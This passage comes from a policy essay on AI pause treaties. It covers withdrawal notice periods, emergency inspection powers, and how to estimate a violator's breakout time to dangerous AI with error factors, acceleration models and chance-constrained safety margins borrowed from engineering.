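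Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving the treaty, based on a scenario in which a country outside it has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep members bound by the treaty while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a survey that Finke cites. The recommendation rests on the assumption that members can neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's build-up. If they could do either, the case for such a short period would be weaker.

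Twelve months' notice protects the states that stay from the state that leaves, while four months' notice protects the state that leaves from outsiders. The interests of the states that stay matter more for setting a floor, but even four months' notice would help them a great deal. If the true breakout time were one year, they would have sixteen months in total, which is enough for a twelve-month wait and three months of action, so even an annual cycle would work.

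That holds only if the departing state respects the notice period. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. The UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A cautious designer would therefore set the minimum breakout time for a violator who gives no notice, and count any notice as extra time.

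### Emergency powers

One objection to a long breakout time is that governments could avoid most of the delay by agreeing on emergency powers in advance. The MIRI draft treaty sets short deadlines and grants several such powers. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The head of the technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research if waiting would be dangerous. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", up to and including military strikes, and the council reviews these actions afterwards.

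If all this worked, the step from suspicion to inspection could take little more than a week. But the council would at first have only the United States and China as members, and it could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one on its own soil. The emergency limits would lapse after 30 days unless both approved them. Force is the only strong measure that neither could veto, and few leaders would want to use it against another nuclear power.

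States may also leave a fast procedure unused, as the Iran snapback illustrates. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but Scher points out that no member has ever used this right.

Technical controls might be more dependable than diplomatic ones. Finke describes proposals in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding the key. For monitored data centres, this would cut response time to almost nothing and remove the need for a joint decision. But Finke does not assume such a system will exist, and it could not halt chips the parties had never found.

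Emergency powers are still worth having because they lower the floor. In the illustrative sum, deciding within a week instead of at quarterly meetings would cut the longest reaction time from ten months to a little over seven. With an error factor of three, the target would fall from thirty months to about twenty-two. Faster decisions would not make estimates of breakout time more accurate, however, so the target would still need a margin above the floor.

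They also don't speed up detection. Even if governments decided instantly and needed only three months to act, inspectors would have to find the violation within nine months to stay within a one-year floor. At Parshall's inspection rate, they would have about a two-in-three chance of doing so. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 7,000 to 18,000 visits a year for a run of 10^26 operations, which is fewer than American workplace-safety inspectors already make.

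## How an AI breakout time is estimated and how wrong the estimate can be

Reaction time sets the shortest breakout time that the designers of a pause can accept. They then have to estimate how long a breakout would take from a given permitted frontier. That estimate combines five inputs, all of them uncertain.

| Input | What the analyst needs to know | Why it is hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | how capable a model the violator can start from | the violator may have kept or stolen one above the limit |
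| Computing power | how many chips the violator can use | some chips may be hidden |
| Algorithms | how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed | published rates differ twentyfold |
| AI assistance | how much faster research goes with help from AI | the help grows as the models improve |
| Danger point | how capable a model must be to count as dangerous | nobody has built one yet |

Even the starting model's abilities are hard to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are both improving and getting harder to measure.

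Researchers often combine chips and algorithms into one measure, effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, defines the increase in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computation to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If developers use twice the computation and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute increases fourfold.

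If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, a violator who needs G times as much as the permitted frontier used will take

T = ln G / ln g years.

Suppose the designers think that dangerous AI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than a violator has, and that the violator could increase its effective compute tenfold a year. They would estimate a breakout time of three years. If dangerous AI needs only 100 times more, the true time is two years. If the 1,000 figure is right but effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the true time is also about two years. If both estimates are wrong in these ways, the true time is about sixteen months, because each error divides the time by about 1.5 and together they divide it by about 2.2.

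More inputs bring more errors, though independent errors partly cancel. If four inputs each have an error factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 2.25 when the errors are independent (the usual rule adds the squares of their logarithms and takes the square root) and about 5 when all four are wrong in the same direction. An estimate of three years would then shrink to sixteen months in the first case and seven months in the second. For AI, the errors are probably correlated to some extent. An analyst who underrates how well current models do research will expect too little from both AI assistance and algorithms, and may also place the danger point too far away.

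### A simple model of acceleration

A constant growth rate leaves out the main reason for worry, which is that AI speeds up its own development. A slightly richer model includes it. Let F be the violator's position on the path to dangerous AI, from 0, where AI gives researchers no help, to 1, where the AI is dangerous. The violator moves along the path at speed

dF/dt = v·exp(ρF).

Here v is the speed without any help from AI, and ρ sets how strongly progress feeds on itself. At the end of the path research runs exp(ρ) times as fast as at the beginning. A small step dF takes dF / (v·exp(ρF)) years, and adding up the steps from F to 1 gives the time left:

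T(F) = (exp(−ρF) − exp(−ρ)) / (vρ).

Suppose that research is ten times faster at the end of the path than at the start, so ρ = ln 10, and that the whole path takes five years. Then vρ = 0.18 and the time left is (10^(−F) − 0.1) / 0.18 years. The first fifth of the path takes about two years and the last fifth about four months. The table also gives the time left if research is thirty times faster at the end, with v unchanged.

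| Pause stops at F = | Time left, tenfold speed-up | Time left, thirtyfold speed-up | Share of the time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 3.6 years | 27% |
| 0.19 | 3 years | 1.8 years | 39% |
| 0.55 | 1 year | 5.4 months | 55% |
| 0.80 | 4 months | 1.5 months | 62% |

The five years and the tenfold speed-up are invented, so the table doesn't show that a real pause must stop at 19% of the way. The pattern in the last column still applies to real cases, because the same mistake about acceleration removes a larger share of a short margin than of a long one.

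Underestimating the final speed-up matters less early in a breakout, and most of a three-year breakout is spent there. If the designers assume a final speed-up of ten and it is actually thirty, research at position F goes 3^F times as fast as they expected. That is only 1.2 times as fast at F = 0.19, but 1.8 times at F = 0.55 and 3 times at the end. A violator who starts at 0.19 spends two of the three years getting to 0.55. A violator who starts at 0.55 skips that stretch and begins where research is already going almost twice as fast as the designers expected.

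The September 2026 proposal applies the same error factor of three to a three-year target and a one-year target, so one year could turn out to be four months. In the model, however, a mistake about acceleration large enough to cut three years to one (a final speed-up of about 140 times instead of ten) would cut one year to less than two months. The proposal may therefore understate the case against a one-year target.

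The pattern is weaker if the designers know the length of the whole path and are wrong only about how the speed changes along it. Keeping the total at five years, a thirtyfold speed-up reduces three years to two and a half and one year to seven and a half months. Some other mistakes behave differently again:

- If v is twice as high as the designers thought, perhaps because the violator has more chips or better researchers, every margin halves. A long margin loses the same share as a short one.
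- If AI becomes dangerous at F = 0.9 instead of 1, every margin loses the same 1.7 months. That is 5% of three years, 14% of one year and nearly half of four months.

For each of these errors, a long margin loses no larger a share of its time than a short one. This advantage depends on progress accelerating. If ρ were close to zero, the model would reduce to steady progress, and a long margin would do better only against errors in the danger point.

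### How fast algorithms improve

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year for how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. That wide range supports the title of Epoch AI's essay on software progress, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which mainly covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In data from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That interval is equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction per year, which is too wide to rule out the high estimate.

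The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach a given test score. It found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Critics answered that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that newer models may use less computation in training by using more when they run.

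As "catch-up" in the title indicates, the rate describes how few resources a developer needs to match something that already exists. It is the right rate for a violator rebuilding a model that the pause has deleted, but it is probably too high for one who must discover how to build something new.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests a figure nearer the low end, about 4.5-fold a year, though it treats substantially higher figures as plausible.

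The disagreement affects breakout time less than it first appears to, because breakout time depends on the logarithm of the rate. For a violator with a fixed number of chips who needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute, the rates give the following breakout times.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
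| 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |

A twentyfold disagreement about the rate becomes a 3.7-fold disagreement about the breakout time. Designers who assumed a middle rate, about eightfold a year, would get the time wrong by a factor of almost two if either extreme were correct. With a one-year floor and a two-year target, that error alone could use up nearly the whole margin.

All these rates come from an industry that had plenty of chips and kept adding more. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual innovations and found that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining came from methods that help more at larger scale. The innovations that work equally well at any scale together gave less than a tenfold gain. A covert project with few chips might therefore progress much more slowly than the historical rates imply. Forethought's *Notes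 on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide. Lengthening an estimate much because of this finding would be risky, since governments should most fear a violator with many chips.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Past AI progress is much easier to measure than future progress is to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale and found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A forecast of how long the next unit will take could be wrong by more than the factor of 1.2 implied by this interval, because the trend may change.

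Within a year the trend seems to have changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

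In the acceleration model, the estimated breakout time depends heavily on this one number. If research now runs s times as fast as it would without AI, and will run S times as fast at the danger point, the time left is (1/s − 1/S) / (vρ). The following results use METR's range and the same invented values as before, and assume that AI causes the whole speed-up.

| Present speed-up | Time left |
|---|---|
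| 1.1 | 4.5 years |
| 1.4 | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 2.2 years |
| 2.9 | 1.4 years |

Even a team with unusual access to a leading laboratory could not narrow this input enough to tell four and a half years from sixteen months.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed, which matters because only acceleration caused by AI will feed on itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants then. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once, in late 2025, and this may be the same improvement arriving later. If so, the speed of progress rose only once, and ρ could be small. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found no sign of the 2024 acceleration on one of its four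 measures, a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

At the other extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. Research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the view that such a shortage would stop any large speed-up, though a shortage could still slow research later. A violator with few chips would presumably run short of computing power sooner than Anthropic would, so ρ may be lower for a covert project than for the industry.

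Data from OpenAI show an even sharper break in a trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend in January 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.066 to take three years, but at the new rate it takes five months.

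That is not a sevenfold error about capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through post-training. The old line made progress look slower than it was. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier.

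The break in the trend may also have an ordinary cause. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall should end when the backlog runs out. But anyone who relied on the old trend would still have been wrong, and a temporary burst could cover much of a breakout, which lasts only a few years.

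Some evidence suggests slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times that measured inside OpenAI and 41 times that measured inside Google. If real research resembles this internal work more than it resembles the benchmark tasks, AI may be further from doing research alone than the benchmarks suggest.

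### Plan A's estimate for a covert project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which presents Plan A as a scenario, gives the most detailed public estimate of a breakout. In one branch, a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents develops AI that outperforms the best human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044.

A reader objected that these dates made no sense. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the scenario without a pause, so the reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The project would start from models that were already widespread, and Plan A's rules on open research would let it read about nearly every new algorithm.

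Plan A's side replied that the covert project would have far fewer chips. The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them doing AI research. The covert project has 1/200 as much computing power as that half. Leaked algorithms would help it, but the plan limits algorithmic research and lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips. *Additional research for Plan A* explains in the discussion below the post that computing power, unlike algorithms, doesn't spread to covert projects.

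The reply answers the objection in principle, but whether it justifies fourteen years depends on how strongly progress depends on chips. "One year of work" means one year for an industry with 100 million H100-equivalents. If speed were proportional to computing power, the same work would take 200 years. If speed rose with the square root of computing power (an exponent of 0.5), it would take about 14 years, the square root of 200. This calculation simplifies Plan A's much larger model, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the exponent. The project would take about five years with an exponent of 0.3 and about forty with 0.7.

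The number of chips is uncertain too. *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later detection, three times as many as the project in the scenario has. Under the square-root rule, that would shorten fourteen years to about eight, and the times implied by the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 3.7. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and substantial uncertainty remains.

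Choosing a different violator changes the estimate more than these errors do. By the same rule, a state that openly quit the agreement with half of the industry's former research chips would need about seventeen months to do that year of work. Plan A's long breakout time therefore doesn't show that a pause would be safe if it left large data centres running under a government that might quit. Its estimate also assumes that the number of chips is fixed at the start of the deal, although the stock may grow during a pause.

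### Random error and bias toward slowness

Errors in an estimate can be random, with forecasters sometimes guessing too long and sometimes too short, or they can come from a shared bias. Averaging several independent forecasts reduces random errors, and a margin covers what remains. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, because the forecasts all err in the same direction. If forecasters nearly always expect progress to be slower than it is, the designers should shorten the central estimate before they add a margin.

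If a three-year estimate has an error factor of two and the errors are random, the pessimistic value is eighteen months, which is above a one-year floor. If forecasts of this kind are also typically twice as long as the truth, the corrected median is eighteen months and the pessimistic value is nine months, which is below the floor.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

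| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% success (most forecasters) | end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| AI scores 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

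The errors that matter for breakout time are the proportional ones. Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in or after August 2025, so the predicted wait was more than three years and the actual wait was about one. The researchers in the 2024 survey expected to wait almost thirty years for something that took less than two. A target of two or three years leaves too little margin for errors this large.

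Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that multiplying their predicted times by one to three would have worked well. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier and deliberately aggressive scenario. Longer-range forecasts have a mixed record. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Nuclear forecasts have also been both too early and too late.

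Todd's examples also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Todd thinks the earlier forecasts of progress were too slow largely because of uncertainty over whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasters may have made the same judgement, in which case the table counts one large error several times. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. After a year of surprises, other forecasters may have corrected too, or may overcorrect.

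Dividing every new estimate by a factor based on the last eighteen months would therefore be a mistake. These forecasts also concern an industry with a growing supply of chips, whereas a covert project would have few and might progress more slowly than its planners expect. But the designers of a pause can at least ask their forecasters how they handled the break in 2024, and compare their earlier predictions with what happened. If progress was consistently faster than predicted, treating the new estimate as a median would give a violator a better than even chance of breaking out sooner than estimated.

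## Choosing a target that keeps the true time above the minimum

Once the designers of a pause have a floor and an estimate with error bars, they still need one number to aim for. They can't be certain that the true breakout time will exceed the floor, so they have to choose how likely it should be. If R is the floor, T the true breakout time and c the chosen confidence, the rule is

P(T ≥ R) ≥ c.

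The target m is the smallest median estimate that meets this condition. The standard in the September 2026 proposal is to be "confident" that the true time is at least one year. The proposal gives no percentage, so the 95% used here is an interpretation.

### Rules that may sometimes fail

Operations researchers call this kind of condition a chance constraint. The standard early source is *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959). The idea came from a planning problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to decide how much heating oil to make, store and ship when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the company's policy was to meet all demand, although some possible winters would have needed more oil than it could supply. They first modelled the weather as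 a game opponent who knew the company's plans and wished it harm, but this seemed wrong. So they assigned probabilities to the weather instead, and wrote the policy as a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

A pause has the same problem. No matter how strict the limit is, someone might discover a much faster route to dangerous AI, so requiring certainty would mean forbidding almost everything.

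Civil engineers use safety factors to deal with uncertain estimates. For example, nobody can see how firmly the soil holds a pile, which is a column driven into the ground to support a bridge or building. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Design and Construction of Driven Pile Foundations*, the engineer multiplies the load by a safety factor that depends on how the builders will check the pile's strength.

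| How builders check the pile | Safety factor | Strength required for a load of 700 kilonewtons |
|---|---|---|
| Load a finished pile and measure how it moves | 2.00 | 1,400 |
| Measure the hammer blows with sensors and analyse them | 2.25 | 1,575 |
| Simulate the hammer blows on a computer | 2.75 | 1,925 |
| Apply a simple formula to the hammer blows | 3.50 | 2,450 |

The load is the same in every row, and the extra strength makes up for a less reliable check. In a pause, the minimum breakout time corresponds to the load, and the target breakout time corresponds to the required strength.

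### From an error factor to a target

To calculate a target, the designers need to know how errors in the estimate are distributed. These errors are mostly proportional. If research goes twice as fast as expected, the breakout time halves, and if it goes half as fast, the time doubles. "Half or double" therefore describes the uncertainty more naturally than "plus or minus a year".

When many independent errors multiply, their logarithms add, and the sum tends toward the bell-shaped normal distribution. Their product then follows a lognormal distribution, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-547* (1995), a technical letter on the reliability of levees and similar structures, explains. A lognormal quantity also can't be negative. If the designers instead used a normal distribution with a mean of three years and a standard deviation of two, they would be assigning a 7% chance to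 a negative breakout time.

The fit is only approximate, since a breakout estimate has few inputs and their errors are probably correlated. But it makes the calculation short:

1. Assume that ln T follows a normal distribution with mean ln m and standard deviation σ.
2. The chance that T falls below the floor is then Φ((ln R − ln m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. To hold that chance to 1 − c, ln m must lie z standard deviations above ln R. For 90%, 95% and 99% confidence, z is 1.28, 1.645 and 2.33.
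4. So ln m = ln R + zσ, which gives **m = R·exp(zσ)**.

Since the error factor k refers to the 5th percentile, k = exp(1.645σ). At 95% confidence, the target is therefore the floor R times k. At other confidence levels, the target is R·k^(z/1.645).

Charnes and Cooper (1963) showed in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* that many chance constraints reduce in this way to a condition with no random quantities. This is useful for a treaty because negotiators can agree on a target in years more easily than on a probability distribution.

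With a floor of one year, the formula gives these targets in years:

| Error factor | σ | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.7 |

For error factors of two to three, the 95% column matches the proposal's "two to three years", but the lower end of that range is less safe. If the error factor is three, a two-year target gives only 85% confidence. If it is five, a two-year target gives 76% and a three-year target gives 87%.

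The proposal compares a three-year target that turns out to be one year with a one-year target that turns out to be four months. With an error factor of three, each has a one in twenty chance of happening. But a one-year target has a one in two chance of leaving the true time below the minimum, because even a small overestimate is enough.

The formula requires the error factor at the target itself. If the main uncertainty is how much AI speeds up research, estimates of short breakout times have larger error factors than estimates of long ones. Designers who took the factor from a one-year estimate would then set the target too high.

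The designers also have to guard against two dangers, self-improving AI and AI that helps with biological attacks. Charnes and colleagues distinguish between requiring each constraint to hold with a given probability and requiring all of them to hold together with that probability. If a limit gives exactly 95% confidence for each danger, the chance that both breakout times exceed the floor could be as low as 90%. To guarantee 95% for the pair, the designers would need 97.5% for each, and with an error factor of three the target would rise to 3.7 years. The increase is smaller if one danger has a much longer breakout time than the other, or if the same mistake would affect both estimates.

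### Uncertain reaction times and biased estimates

So far the floor has been exactly one year, but reaction time is uncertain too. Structural engineers have the same problem when they know neither the strength of a structure nor the load on it. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers treats both as lognormal and divides the logarithm of their ratio by their combined spread. With breakout time in place of strength and reaction time in place of load, the target becomes

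m = R·exp(z·√(σ_T² + σ_R²)),

where R is now the median reaction time, and σ_T and σ_R are the spreads of breakout time and reaction time in logarithms.

Suppose the median reaction time is one year and σ_R is 0.4. The reaction would then take between about six and 23 months nine times in ten. With an error factor of three for breakout time, the combined spread is √(0.67² + 0.4²) = 0.78, and the target rises from three years to about 3.6. Multiplying the two pessimistic values would give 5.8 years, which is too cautious unless short breakouts and slow reactions always occur together.

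Long reaction times and short breakout times may tend not to occur together. A small hidden project takes longer to find, but it also has fewer chips and so needs longer to break out. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of 0.5, the target would fall to 2.6 years, lower than with a fixed reaction time. If instead the violator's AI was better than expected and also helped to hide the project, the correlation would be negative and the target would rise. Nobody has measured this correlation, so assuming the two times are independent is a reasonable starting point.

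Bias matters more than an uncertain reaction time. If estimates of breakout time typically run b times too long, the target must be b times as long:

m = b·R·exp(zσ).

With an error factor of three and estimates that tend to be twice the true time, the target is six years, or 7.2 if reaction time is also uncertain. Designers can correct for the bias by halving the estimates or doubling the target, but doing both counts it twice.

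It is less clear whether such a bias exists today. Forecasters badly underestimated some recent advances, but when Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025, it found most of the median predictions fairly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. However, test scores over one year are easier to forecast than the time a secret project would need.

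Designers who are unsure about the bias can account for that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose they think it equally likely that estimates are right on average or that they average twice the true time. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they need a target of about 4.9 years. This is closer to the six years needed with the bias than to the three needed without it, because most of the failures would happen if the bias is real.

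### How far to trust the confidence level

Whether 95% is the right level depends on how bad a breakout would be, and no calculation can settle it. US rules for small aircraft (eCFR, *Title 14*) require designers to assume material strengths "with probabilities that account for the criticality" of each part. By that reasoning, a breakout that could threaten everyone would call for a level above 95%. With an error factor of three, going from 95% to 99% would add almost 21 months to the target.

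The 5% also means something different for a pause than for heating oil. An oil company faces a new winter every year, so it can expect to run short in about one year in twenty, and when it ran short in the past, others took emergency measures to relieve the crisis. Under a pause, the main errors affect every possible violation, because if the designers have misjudged how fast AI research can go, they have misjudged it for every violator. The 5% is therefore the chance that the limit is too loose from the start, and emergency measures may not work against AI that has already become dangerous.

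Governments also choose whether to violate the pause. A government that knows its own chips and methods may know its breakout time better than the inspectors do, and it might cheat only if it expected to finish before anyone could respond. Most attempted breakouts would then succeed, even if the chance that any violator could succeed were only 5%. The calculation therefore limits how often a quick breakout is possible, but it doesn't show what share of attempts other governments would stop.

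Aircraft designers have more experience to support their margins. US rules require most aircraft structures to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, find no single origin for the number. The US Army Air Corps made it a formal requirement in the 1930s, partly because aircraft built to roughly that strength were already flying safely. The paper also warns engineers not to rely on the factor to cover mistakes in the structural analysis. It mainly covers loads above the expected maximum and parts that are thin but acceptable. Designers of a pause would have no such record of safe operation, and their margin would have to cover mistakes in the analysis, because those are the errors they have most reason to expect.

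The far end of the distribution is therefore important, but the evidence is weakest there. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers acknowledges that engineers have to assume a distribution to calculate a probability of failure. Suppose the logarithm of the error factor follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more common than in the lognormal case. If the error factor at the 5th percentile is still three, the targets compare as follows.

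| Confidence | Lognormal errors | More large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 99% | 4.7 years | 8.3 years |

At 90% or 95% confidence, the choice of distribution makes little difference, but at 99% it nearly doubles the target. A target set for 99% confidence would therefore depend mostly on a guess about the distribution.

Even the 5th percentile may be wrong, because analysts often make their error bars too narrow. In 1975 a large US government study estimated the chance that a nuclear reactor would melt down. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not decide whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". They blamed poor data, weak statistics and failures that could disable several safety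 systems at once. An analysis by the company Science Applications, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, put the average estimate about 12 times too high and also judged the error bars too small, by a factor of 13.

If the true σ is twice the stated one, a pause designed for a 5% risk actually has a 21% risk. To bring it back to 5%, the designers would have to square the error factor, which would raise a three-year target to nine years.

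### What better measurement is worth

Better measurement is an alternative to a longer target, as the highway engineers' table suggests. Their manual also compares several methods' predictions of a pile's strength with load test results. If the errors are lognormal, we can convert the reported scatter into error factors.

| Prediction method | Typical scatter (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Error factor |
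|---|---|---|
| Sensor measurements during driving, with analysis | 22% | 1.4 |
| Computer simulation | 35% | 1.7 |
| Calculation from soil data alone | 68% | 2.8 |
| Engineering News formula of 1893 | 74% | 3.0 |

The Federal Highway Administration doesn't recommend the Engineering News formula for piles, whatever the safety factor. According to one review cited in its manual, piles designed with the formula had between half and sixteen times the strength they needed. An AI breakout estimate with an error factor of three would be about as imprecise. Bridge builders can reject the formula because they have better methods, but nobody can run a test breakout to improve the AI estimate.

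The manual also warns about elaborate methods. In 1942 the engineer Ralph Peck looked at load tests in which the average pile failed at 91 tons, and found that assuming 91 tons for every pile would have been more accurate than any of the formulas in the study. Designers of a pause could similarly compare a detailed breakout model with a simple average of past development times to see which is more accurate.

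AI researchers have already reduced the uncertainty in one relevant measurement, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of the 95% range then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. This roughly corresponds to a drop in the error factor used here from 3.5 to 2. The upper end is the one that matters for a pause, because a violator who starts from a model more capable than estimated will break out sooner than expected.

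This improves only one input to a breakout estimate. The range also leaves out how much METR's tasks differ from real research, because METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling those same tasks. Models also soon became too capable for the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Under a pause, however, the permitted frontier would stop advancing, and evaluators would have time to build harder tests for it.

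Suppose this kind of research reduces the error factor for breakout time from three to two. With a one-year minimum, the targets fall as follows.

| Assumption | Target before | Target after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% confidence | 3 years | 2 years |
| 99% confidence | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 95% confidence, with σ_R = 0.4 for reaction time | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |

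If the parties want 95% confidence that the true breakout time is above the minimum, better measurement would let them set the target a year lower. In the acceleration model, with its invented figures of a five-year path and a tenfold final speed-up, they could then move the permitted frontier from 19% to 34% of the way to dangerous AI without taking more risk.

Reducing the error factor from three to two would be hard. When errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and researchers would have to remove about 60% of that sum. If five inputs contributed equally, knowing one perfectly would reduce the factor only to 2.7, and researchers would need to know three perfectly to reach two. They should therefore start with the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty.

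Research can also show that a limit needs tightening, because a study that narrows the error bars will usually move the central estimate too. Suppose the parties have set a limit with a median breakout time of three years and an error factor of three, and then learn enough to cut the factor to two. They now need a median of only two years, but there is about a one-in-five chance that the new median is below two, in which case they would have to tighten the limit. Otherwise they could loosen it.

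This is an argument for letting the limit change as evidence arrives. Charnes and colleagues distinguish decisions fixed in advance from decision rules that respond to observations at each stage. The parties could start with a three-year target and state beforehand what evidence would justify a two-year one. They would need to apply the same test to evidence for a longer target, because acting only on evidence for a shorter one would gradually make the limit too optimistic.

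### Costs the rule leaves out

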